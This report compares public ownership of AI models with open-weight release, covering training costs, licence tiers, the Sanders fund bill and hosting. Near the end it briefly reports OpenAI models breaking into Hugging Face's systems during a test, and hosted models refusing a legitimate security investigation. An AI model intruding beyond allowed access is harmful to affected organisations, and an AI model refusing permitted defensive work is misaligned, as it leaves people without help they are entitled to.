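# Public ownership and open-weight release as ways to make foundation models broadly available

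## Foundation models, their weights and how people get to use them

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. Few users have their own copy of one. The rest have hosted access, which means the model stays on the provider's computers and people reach it through a chat page or a programming interface. The provider sets the price and the rules and can change or end the service. For the strongest models, that provider is a private company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark results into one score, were all closed. This means that their makers offered hosted access but did not release the models themselves.

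Two proposals would make foundation models more broadly available. In the first, which is one form of public ownership, a state body runs a model and offers it to users as a service. In the second, a model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, so that anyone with the right hardware can run it. A government can also do both. Comparing the proposals requires knowing what a model consists of, what resources each stage of its development and use requires, and how much of it a developer can release.

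### What weights are

A model's architecture determines which quantities the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. The weights are the values used in that arithmetic. They start out largely random, and training adjusts billions of them at a time to improve the model's predictions. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, similarly defines weights as learned values that, combined with the architecture, turn an input into an output. Nobody can tell what a model has learned, or why it answers as it does, by reading its weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, calls weights "the most inscrutable component".

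A model's weights are stored as a file, which can be small or very large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of six models. The smallest has a weights file of 2.2 gigabytes and fits on a phone. The largest takes 758 gigabytes, two bytes for each of its 379 billion numbers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion numbers, and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

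Many large models use only a small part of their weights to process each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. According to Moonshot's page for *Kimi K3*, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights are active for any one token. This saves arithmetic but very little memory, because the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to be kept available.

### A model's life, step by step

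**Data.** A developer begins by collecting text and, increasingly, generating it. The *K2-Horizon* team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which were written by other models. Generating data takes computing time of its own, usually measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating training data for Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. A newcomer can skip much of this work by building on what others publish. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026), for example, used every public part of the pre-training collection released by the chip maker Nvidia. But *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that volunteers with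 ordinary hardware struggle even to download and store such collections, and that unclear copyright makes it risky to pass data on.

**The first training run.** In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such adjustments and 15.1 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of training for its 32-billion-parameter model, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That total includes two short later stages on selected data and long documents.

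Such a run also needs people who can fix it when training goes wrong. At one point the prediction error of the big K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers restarted from the nearest saved copy, but the same jump kept happening until they went back some 3,500 steps. The *K2-Horizon* team had to go back past the latest saved copy 40 times in all.

The final run also takes less computing time than the work leading up to it. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, excluding data generation, and 82% of that went on experiments, failed runs and settings that the team tried and dropped. Smaller models need far less. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on one such model that its makers call sovereign, gives about 250,000 GPU-hours for everything from pre-training onwards, nearly all of it for the first run. Still, only rich companies and institutions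 with a supercomputer or a generous backer can carry out this step.

**Post-training.** A pre-trained model continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The developer shows it worked examples, then lets it attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that succeed. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this took 13.3 days. The team trained five specialist versions (search and tool use among them), merged their weights into one model and trained it on a last round of examples. Teaching a model to reason at length takes much more electricity than teaching it to answer directly. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Morrison and colleagues found that it took 17 times as much, and 87% of that went into generating practice attempts.

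Adapting a finished model is the first step in development that a university department or a small firm can take, provided that somebody has given them the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to adapting models, uses a single GPU to train a small add-on for a 14-billion-parameter model and eight to retrain all of the model's weights. Small organisations will usually lack records of how people use a model and which answers they prefer, because these accumulate with whoever hosts it. Tan and colleagues see this as an advantage for closed providers that compounds over time.

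**Inference**, which means running the trained model to answer requests, continues for as long as the model is in use. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A 32-billion-parameter model from the K2-Horizon family, at 70 gigabytes, just about fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. The 758-gigabyte model fits on a server with eight of the larger chips its developers used, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes. Kimi K3 does not fit on such a server, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) calls it impractical to run locally. Each conversation in progress also needs memory, and *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites work in which many users and long texts raised the memory requirement by a factor of two or three.

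Who can run a model therefore depends almost entirely on its size. Anyone with a recent phone can run the smallest K2-Horizon model. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, and the best that runs on a single server scored 10 points below.

A file of model weights from 2026 will work just as well in 2030, but people will compare it with the models of 2030. Mozilla estimated, from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, that open-weight models reach a given level about 4.4 months after closed ones, and noted that the gap reopens with every round of releases. Keeping up requires preparing data and training a new model from scratch. Anyone who can do only the later training steps has to wait for a developer who can do the early ones, and that developer may not publish its weights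 again.

### From hosted access to fully open models

Developers can choose how much to publish, from nothing to everything. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on labels for the more open part of this range. The last four rows of the table below use these labels.

| Release | What the developer hands over | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
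| Hosted access | Answers only | Send requests; retrain only if the provider offers it |
| Gated weights | Weights, to applicants it approves | Run and adapt the model on agreed terms |
| Weights available | Weights and running code, free, under a licence with restrictions | Run and adapt, within limits on business use, place or purpose |
| Open weights | Weights and running code under an open source licence | Run, adapt and pass on for any purpose |
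| Open source AI | Training code too, and the training data unless law or technology prevents sharing it | Study how the developer made the model and build a close equivalent |
| Open source AI with open data | Everything, including all training data | Repeat the work from the beginning |

In ordinary usage, "open-weight" covers every row in which anyone may download the weights, and "fully open" covers the last two. The difference between "weights available" and "open weights" depends on the licence, which can change from one version of a model to the next. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 was a standard open source text with one added condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue display the model's name. Its licence for K3 is stricter. RedMonk reports that Alibaba moved to more permissive terms with one of its Qwen models, putting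 a 27-billion-parameter version under an ordinary open source licence while keeping commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. It is also unsettled whether copyright applies to weights. If it does not, licences that depend on copyright have little legal basis.

The step from open weights to fully open is larger, and few developers of prominent models take it. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open source AI says people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To do so, they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share the data, the definition accepts a thorough description. According to the Open Source Initiative's (2026)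 account of the negotiations, the G7 text is slightly stricter because it excuses a developer from publishing data only when sharing is legally or technically impossible.

Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none published the data recipe this definition asks for. Mozilla prints a checklist next to the finding, but it is the Initiative's older ten-point definition for software, which has no item on training data and so can't show how close the sixteen came. Fully open models do exist. Olmo 3 is one, and so is K2-Horizon, which came out after Mozilla's count. Mozilla's introduction also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together. Still, the finding shows that prominent models are rarely fully open.

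The missing data matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. They can experiment on the finished model if they have only its weights, but they can't see the choices that shaped it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes how these hidden choices "become the defaults downstream". Researchers can learn more when they also have the data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 so that researchers can trace a chain of reasoning back to the training text behind it.

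### Public goods, club goods and computing time

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep people from using it. A private good, such as a sandwich, is both. A public good is neither, and the usual example is the beam of a lighthouse. Club goods, such as a subscription film service, are excludable but not rival, at least until they get crowded.

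A published weights file is neither rival nor excludable. Downloading it leaves no less for anyone else, and once thousands of people have copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them. A restrictive licence can partly exclude users, mostly large companies that have to worry about lawsuits. A closed model's weights are just as copyable, but because they are unpublished, the owner can sell access to the model, so they work as a club good. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset uses nothing up, but documenting it, hosting it and defending its licence all take labour. The same is true of weights.

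Computing time is both rival and excludable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for one model on eight GPUs. A user gets 199 tokens a second at best, but the typical user gets 79 when 64 sessions run at once. Sharing a server still makes sense, because total output is far higher with 64 sessions, at around 5,000 tokens a second. However, each extra user slows the others a little, and eventually users have to queue. The server's owner can easily exclude someone by closing their account.

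To use a model, people need both the file and the computing time to run it. Tan and colleagues therefore call frontier models "impure public goods", because the weights may be free to all but are "inert" without computing and energy, which are private goods. They compare this to a library whose books are free to everyone but whose catalogue has grown so vast that readers cannot find anything without hiring a guide. The argument is weaker for smaller models. A 2.2-gigabyte model needs only a phone the user already owns, so the file comes close to being a pure public good, whereas Kimi K3 needs a rack of servers. Of the two proposals, open-weight release gives away the file but leaves people to find the computing time, while a state-run provider supplies computing time and may or may not give away the file.

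### Four tests of availability

"Broadly available" can mean several things that do not always go together, and it helps to ask about them separately.

A model's usability depends on how easily someone with an ordinary device, no special skills and little money can use it. A free chat page does well by this standard, but a 1.56-terabyte download on its own does badly.

Some users need to adapt a model to their own purposes. A hospital may want one that handles its own records, or a ministry one that is good in a minority language. Anyone who has the weights, a few GPUs and the skill to use them can make these changes. Under hosted access, users can adapt the model only in the ways the provider allows.

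Outsiders can examine a closed model only through its answers, and Tan and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot verify which version they are testing. They can study a model's internal workings if they have its weights, and investigate where a behaviour came from if they have its training data.

*Can they rely on it staying available?* Users need to know whether the present model will still be there next year on the same terms, and whether a successor will follow when it falls behind. Anyone who has downloaded the weights and can run them can keep using the present model, but the download doesn't guarantee a successor. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's widely used Llama models. According to RedMonk, Meta had promised weights for newer models but had not published them by early September 2026. People who rely on hosted access can lose the present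 model and get no successor, as happened to users of Alibaba's free coding tool when the company withdrew it in April 2026.

The first three tests resemble the Open Source Initiative's freedoms to use, modify and study, but they measure whether people are able to do these things rather than whether they are permitted to. A licence can permit all three for a model that someone with only a laptop cannot run.

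## Forms of public ownership and how they differ from open-weight release

"Public ownership of AI" can mean at least five things. A state can hold shares in AI companies, take over a whole company, run a model itself and offer it to users, pay a university or laboratory to build one, or join other states in a shared laboratory. Of these, only running a model and offering it to users gives people access without a further decision.

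| Arrangement | What the state has | Who gains access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Public equity stake | Shares, with votes and dividends | Nobody new; the company goes on offering what it likes |
| Nationalisation | The whole company | Whoever the new owner decides to serve |
| State-run provider | A public body that operates a model | Everyone it admits, as hosted access |
| Public funding of a model | A contract or grant with the builders | Nobody, unless the builders publish the weights or someone hosts the model |
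| Shared multinational laboratory | A part share in a joint body | Whoever the founding agreement names |

Public funding has already produced usable models. K2-Horizon and Switzerland's Apertus both have published weights, but a ministry could also pay for a model and keep it for its own staff. Multinational laboratories are still mostly proposals, under names such as "CERN for AI" and "Airbus for AI".

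### Shares in the companies: the Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would create a state-owned investment fund, like the one that holds Norway's oil money, to own half of every large American AI company.

The bill would create an excise tax that companies would pay in newly issued shares, leaving the Treasury with 50% of the outstanding shares in every class. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then hold 100 of 200. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company, so a founder's 20% stake would fall to 10%. If the company later issued ten shares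 to its employees, it would owe the government another ten to keep the public stake at half.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. A company with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part, and the fund would own half of that part only. A developer above the receipts threshold would owe the same 50% whether or not it published its models' weights.

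A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders supply, with no more than four from one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue those goals even against a company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. This fits Sanders's statement to reporters that he wanted the public to be able "to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

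*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the fund at $7 trillion "at current valuations" and the first annual payment at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each to about 340 million people, which matches the stated payment. The $7 trillion figure implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, since the fund would own half of them. It also assumes that investors would value them as highly after the government had taken half the votes.

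The annual payment is harder to believe. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because dividends go to all shareholders and the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. If share prices fell, the fund would bear half the loss, and the public payments would shrink with it. The press release says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, which is true only in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares.

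Roll Call gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress, but others besides Sanders have raised the idea of a public stake. President Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public", and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. The American Action Forum counted more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration had already taken direct stakes.

These measures would not provide anyone with a model. Sanders's section-by-section summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers the tax, the fund and its commission, reporting rules, penalties, measures against moving offshore, and the break-up of mixed companies. No section requires a company to serve more people, charge them less or publish weights. The commission could press for such things on grounds of fair competition, but it could also vote against releasing weights on grounds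 of public safety. Citizens who received the $1,000 could spend some of it on a chatbot subscription, but the company would set the terms.

Ten days before the bill came out, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who share the senator's aims, criticised the plan from the left. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) expect a state that owns AI shares to start behaving like a shareholder. If doubling Nvidia's value doubles that part of the fund, its managers will want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, and the government will be tempted to regulate less strictly. Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies but, in their view, has not made those companies any greener. They make the same complaint about American public pension funds, where the legal duty to earn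 a return overrides any wish to use the shares for the public good.

The bill partly addresses this. It would remove the conflict with fiduciary duty that constrains pension funds, and it would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. But the payout is a percentage of the fund's market value, so every voter who receives a payment, and every member of Congress who has promised one, would have a reason to want AI share prices to rise.

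The American Action Forum has nearly the opposite worry, that politicians would use the board seats for their own ends and that having one owner in every boardroom would weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but that seems hard to enforce when all the commission's representatives have the same five goals.

### A model offered as a public service

Sanders and Schneier would pursue the bill's two aims separately. They would share the wealth through taxes, for instance on the energy that data centres use. To influence the technology, they want what they call an AI public option, meaning models that public institutions develop and operate under democratic control, alongside private ones.

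A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones rather than replacing them. The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott gave the idea a general treatment in their 2019 book *The Public Option*, and Americans know the phrase mainly from debates about health insurance. A public option helps its users directly, and it can also help people who never use it, because private companies that charge more have to offer something better or lose customers. This indirect benefit depends on how close a substitute the public service is. A slow, weak public model won't push down the price of a strong private one, but it may put pressure on private companies in other ways. Sanders and Schneier claim only this for Apertus, which they concede does not seriously compete with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks. They praise its developers' openness about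 how they made it and their respect for copyright.

Schneier's earlier *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) is more explicit about what the government would provide. Federally funded foundation models would be "provided as a public service", setting a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match. The government would exert its influence mainly through design decisions in training and deployment. Schneier also lists questions the public would have a say in, including how to share access when demand exceeds computing capacity and how to license access for sensitive uses such as policing. Only a model's host can ration access in this way or cut off a police force that breaks the terms of use, so Schneier's public option is at least partly a hosted service. He also wants researchers and small firms to build on it, which they could do with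 either hosted access or weights.

The columnist Ezra Klein made a similar suggestion at the end of May 2026 in a New York Times column, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*. In a syndicated printing, titled *There's something else we should be worrying about*, he writes that "perhaps" there should be "at least one frontier-level model under direct public control". A frontier-level model is one about as capable as the best in existence. This is much more ambitious than Apertus, but Klein gives it one sentence and doesn't say who would build the model, who could use it or whether the state would publish its weights. Direct public control might even be a reason not to publish them, since a developer can't recall published weights.

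Klein spends longer on computing time. He worries that Goldman Sachs can afford enormous amounts of it and public universities cannot, and he wants the government to buy some for public purposes. He also wants the government to guarantee a market for AI-made solutions to public problems, as it did for Covid vaccines, and imagines an AI system that helps people do their taxes. A government could do all of these things with models rented from private companies, without the frontier-level public model.

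*The government has no business in AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replies to Klein that a public model would be obsolete before it was finished. It argues that the government would have to bid for scarce chips and engineers against the richest companies in history, and that members of Congress would fight over where to put the data centres. It cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, as a sign of what to expect. These are serious objections to building a frontier-level model, but they have less force against a public body that downloads and runs a good open-weight model. Such a body would still need data centres and competent staff, though it would not have to compete with those companies to train a model.

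A government can also gain control of a frontier-level model by taking over a company that already has one. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed this in August 2026 as a response if investors lose faith in the two companies. The proposal would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, and the part that runs the computers would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. This goes further than a public option, because the state would replace two of the main private providers instead of competing with them. Investors have not lost faith so far, and Anthropic went public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever.

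Nationalisation is the only one of these arrangements that would give the state a working service with an enormous number of users on the first day. Whether more people then got access would depend on why the state had stepped in. Schneier and Sanders want AI as a public good, while the journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), calls it "a weapon of mass destruction" that oligarchs should not hold. A government that took over the companies for Ackerman's reason might well restrict their models more tightly than the companies had.

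### Two ways of classifying public AI

Advocates use "public AI" to mean AI that is publicly accessible, publicly accountable and supported by lasting public institutions, but they disagree about what the term covers. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University white paper, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) count only what governments direct. They include chips, computing centres and applications as well as models, but exclude open-source projects without government backing. They sort government programmes into four approaches according to who does the work.

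In *outsourced provision*, the government buys or subsidises what private firms supply. In India, for example, ten companies bid to supply the IndiaAI programme with more than 18,000 GPUs, which they still own and rent out at a discount for an initial 36 months. This approach is quick, but it leaves the state dependent on its suppliers.

*Networked collaboration* means that the government funds universities and research institutes, which largely direct their own work. In 2017, Canada gave a research organisation 125 million Canadian dollars to set up three AI institutes. The approach trains people and supports research that would never make a profit. But to rival private companies, such a network needs a scale and length of commitment that few governments have managed.

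*State-corporate fusion* is possible where rulers already own or steer large firms, as in the United Arab Emirates. A state fund holds a stake in G42, the country's leading AI company, whose chairman at the time of the paper was the national security adviser and the president's brother. The government can direct such a company closely, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a given decision serves the public or the ruling family.

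In the fourth approach, *public options*, the government funds and runs a service alongside private ones. The main example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a public supercomputer open to companies as well as researchers. Users apply with a description of their project and buy computing time in blocks; in 2025 the smallest block cost about $1,400. The drawback is that the government has to keep paying for the service and build up the expertise to run it.

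These categories describe programmes, so one country can appear several times. The Emirates, for instance, also have a public option in Sitaraman and Parek's sense, because a state research institute produces the Falcon models. The classification helps show whom a government will depend on, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use a model, because it doesn't sort programmes by what they supply. India's and Japan's programmes both supply computing time, Canada's mainly supplies researchers, and the public option category includes both a supercomputer and a language model.

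Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, use a scale instead of separate boxes. Their "gradient of publicness" asks how open and accessible a project is, whether it serves a public purpose, and how far the public controls it. The scale has six levels:

1. Companies share components, as Meta did with the programming toolkit PyTorch.
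2. Companies run platforms that serve a public purpose, such as Hugging Face's site for sharing models.
3. Governments pay for supercomputers, such as those of the European Union's AI Factories.
4. Public funding produces datasets and tools for anyone to use. The example is Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech.
5. A developer releases a fully open model but trains it on commercial computers. The example is Olmo.
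6. The data, the model and the computers are all public, as with Spain's Alia.

The two papers, published in the same month, disagree about Olmo. Its developer is a private non-profit, so it probably falls outside Sitaraman and Parek's definition of public. Sieker and colleagues place it one step below the top of their scale, and two steps above a government supercomputer, because they rate openness as well as control. That makes sense for a funder who wants both, and Sieker and colleagues say they want at least one fully open model to stay close to the state of the art.

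But a single scale has trouble with projects that have a lot of public control and little openness, or the reverse. Suppose a government trained a model with public money on public computers, offered it to every citizen through a chat page, and kept the weights secret. The model would be under complete public control but almost entirely closed, so its place on the scale is not obvious, even though it is one natural reading of what Klein is asking for.

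### Who builds a model and what they release

Who builds a model is a separate question from what the builder releases. The builder may be a company or a state, including the universities and institutes the state funds. It may offer only a hosted service or also release the weights.

| | Service only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| **A state builds it** | No clear example open to the general public | K2-Horizon, from a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi |
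| **A company builds it** | ChatGPT and Claude | Kimi K3, from Moonshot |

Three of the four cells have well-known examples, which show that ownership does not determine whether a developer releases its weights. Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic are all private companies, but Moonshot publishes its weights while the other two withhold those of their leading models. The Sanders bill would not move any model to another cell, since a company half in public hands could keep selling hosted access as before. Nationalising OpenAI would move ChatGPT up a row, into public ownership, perhaps without its users noticing any change. If OpenAI instead published the weights behind ChatGPT, the model would move one column to the right, into open-weight release, and the company would keep the same shareholders.

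The remaining cell, where a state builds a model and offers it only as a service, appears to be empty if the service must be open to the general public. No state in 2026 seems to run a general-purpose AI service for everyone, on its own model or anyone else's, as a permanent public service in the way that many states run a post office. Schneier and Sanders come closest to claiming otherwise. They write that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, and that these countries, along with Germany and Australia, have supercomputing centres that give the public access to run AI models. But they name no service that an ordinary person could open and use, and a centre that takes applications from research groups is not one. Research institutes can also put up chat pages to demonstrate their models, but without any commitment to keep them running.

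One likely reason for the gap is that a public builder has no sales to protect. Publishing the weights costs it little and lets other people pay for the computers that run the model, while hosting a service for a whole population is a large and permanent expense. This could change if a state built the frontier-level model that Klein has in mind. Its government might decide that the weights were too dangerous to publish, and would then have to choose between hosting the model and keeping it from the public.

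Some builders fit neither row of the grid, such as Olmo's non-profit developer and the state-linked companies of the United Arab Emirates. The grid also leaves out who runs the model after release. Once the weights are public, a city, a university or a rival company can offer hosted access to a model that somebody else trained. A government could therefore become a provider without building a model, as long as some developer keeps publishing good ones.

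## Who can use a model, and who can cut them off

Most people can use a published model only if somebody runs it for them, which is the main argument for a state-run provider. But anyone who depends on a host can lose access if the host changes its mind or a government orders it to stop, and this is the main argument for publishing the weights. The strength of each argument depends on the model's size and who wants to use it.

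### Why open weights may need a service

Tan and colleagues argue that open weights will not give broad access without public infrastructure to run them. The argument has three premises:

1. Weights do nothing until someone runs them.
2. Large models need hardware and skills that most people lack.
3. The hosts who fill this gap set their own terms.

If all three are true, publishing the weights of a large model makes most people dependent on a host instead of the developer.

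Model weights do nothing until someone runs them. People disagree about how many users can run them, and about how much it matters if the rest have to rely on someone else.

Running a model is hard even for professionals. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge with open models, 23% named complex deployment, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Open models also ended up in working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A school or small shop with no developer would find running a model even harder.

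Small models are an exception because people can run them without a host. Willison had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a laptop in November 2026. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. But the cassava model does only one job, and general-purpose models that fit on a single GPU are well behind the leading models. Tan and colleagues add that models on people's own machines lack much of what hosted services include, such as document search, links to other tools, guaranteed uptime and continual updates. Users can add some of these features with free software if they know how. The premise about hardware and skills therefore holds only for tasks that small models can't do well.

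Another reply is that commercial hosts already serve the large open models cheaply. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) points out that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and in August 2026 eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights. Their users needed an account and a way to pay, but did not need their own GPU.

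Hosts set their own terms, but they compete, so a customer who dislikes one host's terms can get the same open-weight model from another. With a closed model, the customer can choose only between the developer and any cloud companies the developer allows to sell it. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, multiplying the price of generated text by between 2.3 and 4.6, other companies remained free to run its published weights and charge less.

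The developer can limit this competition through the licence. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) notes that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. Such terms are becoming common. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns companies to expect limits on commercial use, volume and acceptable purposes, and sometimes a ban on using a model's output to train a competitor. Few companies can host a model as large as Kimi K3, and even fewer will if each needs a separate agreement with the developer.

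Tan and colleagues answer that the case for commercial hosting "confuses current availability with long-term stability", because hosts come and go and can revoke their terms. Their main example is the risk that Meta will stop releasing Llama models or tighten the licence. But that risk comes from the developer, not the hosts. Hosts could keep serving the old models under the old licence unless Meta had reserved a right to revoke it, as critics of the Llama licence say it did. Their argument is therefore much stronger for future models than for existing ones.

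Commercial hosting leaves a smaller gap in access than the original argument suggests. But some people can't pay even a price close to the cost of computing, or have no bank card that a foreign company accepts, and no host has a duty to serve them.

### What a state-run provider could promise

The argument for a state-run provider is that people could use one service without having to choose a model or own a GPU. Taxes would cover all or most of the cost, so the price could be low or zero. The law could also require the provider to serve everyone, as it requires many post offices to deliver to remote farms. No state runs such a service for the general public yet, so the evidence has to come from what governments have done with other computing services and with private models.

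A publicly owned model would probably be available only to people in the country that funds it. Taxpayers who fund a service tend to want it for themselves, and many public libraries lend only to people with a local address. A government may also have security reasons for keeping foreigners out. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. A state-run provider that required users to log in with a national identity number could have blocked only the foreign nationals. It could just as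 easily shut out refugees, visitors and people without papers.

A low price leads to rationing, because computing time used by one person is unavailable to others, and users who pay nothing have little reason to hold back. How tight the rationing would be depends on how people use the service. The eight-GPU server described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* produced around 5,000 tokens a second in total, or 432 million a day if it ran continuously. If every resident wanted ten 500-token answers a day, one server could serve about 86,000 people. A country of ten million would need about 116 servers, or several times that number to handle busy hours, which seems manageable. But a programmer whose AI agent uses ten million tokens a day would use as much as 2,000 of these residents. A free service would need quotas for heavy users or a rule about whose work comes first. Private hosts deal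 with the same scarcity by charging more, which favours people with money. A public provider can favour hospitals and schools instead, but someone has to decide who gets priority.

Like any host, the state would also be able to **log what users ask**. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A company can close a user's account, but a government can also refuse them a visa, stop their benefits or prosecute them. Parliament could ban the provider from keeping logs or sharing them with the police, but the provider would then find it harder to notice misuse.

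Whoever hosts a model can also set **content rules** for it, though governments can impose such rules without owning the service. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe how China requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. A state that ran the service itself could set such rules with no company to object or go to court. The rules of the developer's country can also shape an open-weight model, a concern the Manhattan Institute raises about Chinese models. But people who have the weights can retrain the model to answer differently, which they couldn't do through a chat page alone.

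A hosted service has two further limits that no law can remove. People without an internet connection can't use it, and people with one can change the model only as far as the host allows. A public host can choose to allow more changes. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, lets researchers inspect and alter the internal workings of open-weight models on shared computers. But it was built for specialists, and its users don't own the computers.

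The model-sharing company Hugging Face faced both the privacy problem and the control problem in July 2026. OpenAI models had broken into its systems during a test, and its security staff wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 actions. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the leading hosted models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. A cautious state-run provider would probably have refused the request too.

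### Who can withdraw a model

Access to a model is worth less if someone else can end it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. It cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of the requests American businesses send to language models through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, a company that has lobbied against restrictions on open weights, but the comparison is useful. The table shows who can cut off whose access.

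| Who acts | A company's hosted model | A state-run service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can end access at any time | Can end it if the developer is also the host; otherwise only through the contract or licence | Can stop releasing new versions but cannot recall copies |
| Host | Usually the same company as the developer | Can close accounts, set quotas or change the model | Can drop the model; users can move to another host or run it themselves |
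| Legislature | Can restrict or ban the service | Can cut its budget or change who may use it | Can restrict hosting, purchases and new releases; private copies survive |
| Regulator or ministry | Can order the company to cut people off | Can do the same, or simply instruct its own staff | Can put pressure on hosts and large firms but can hardly find a copy on a laptop |

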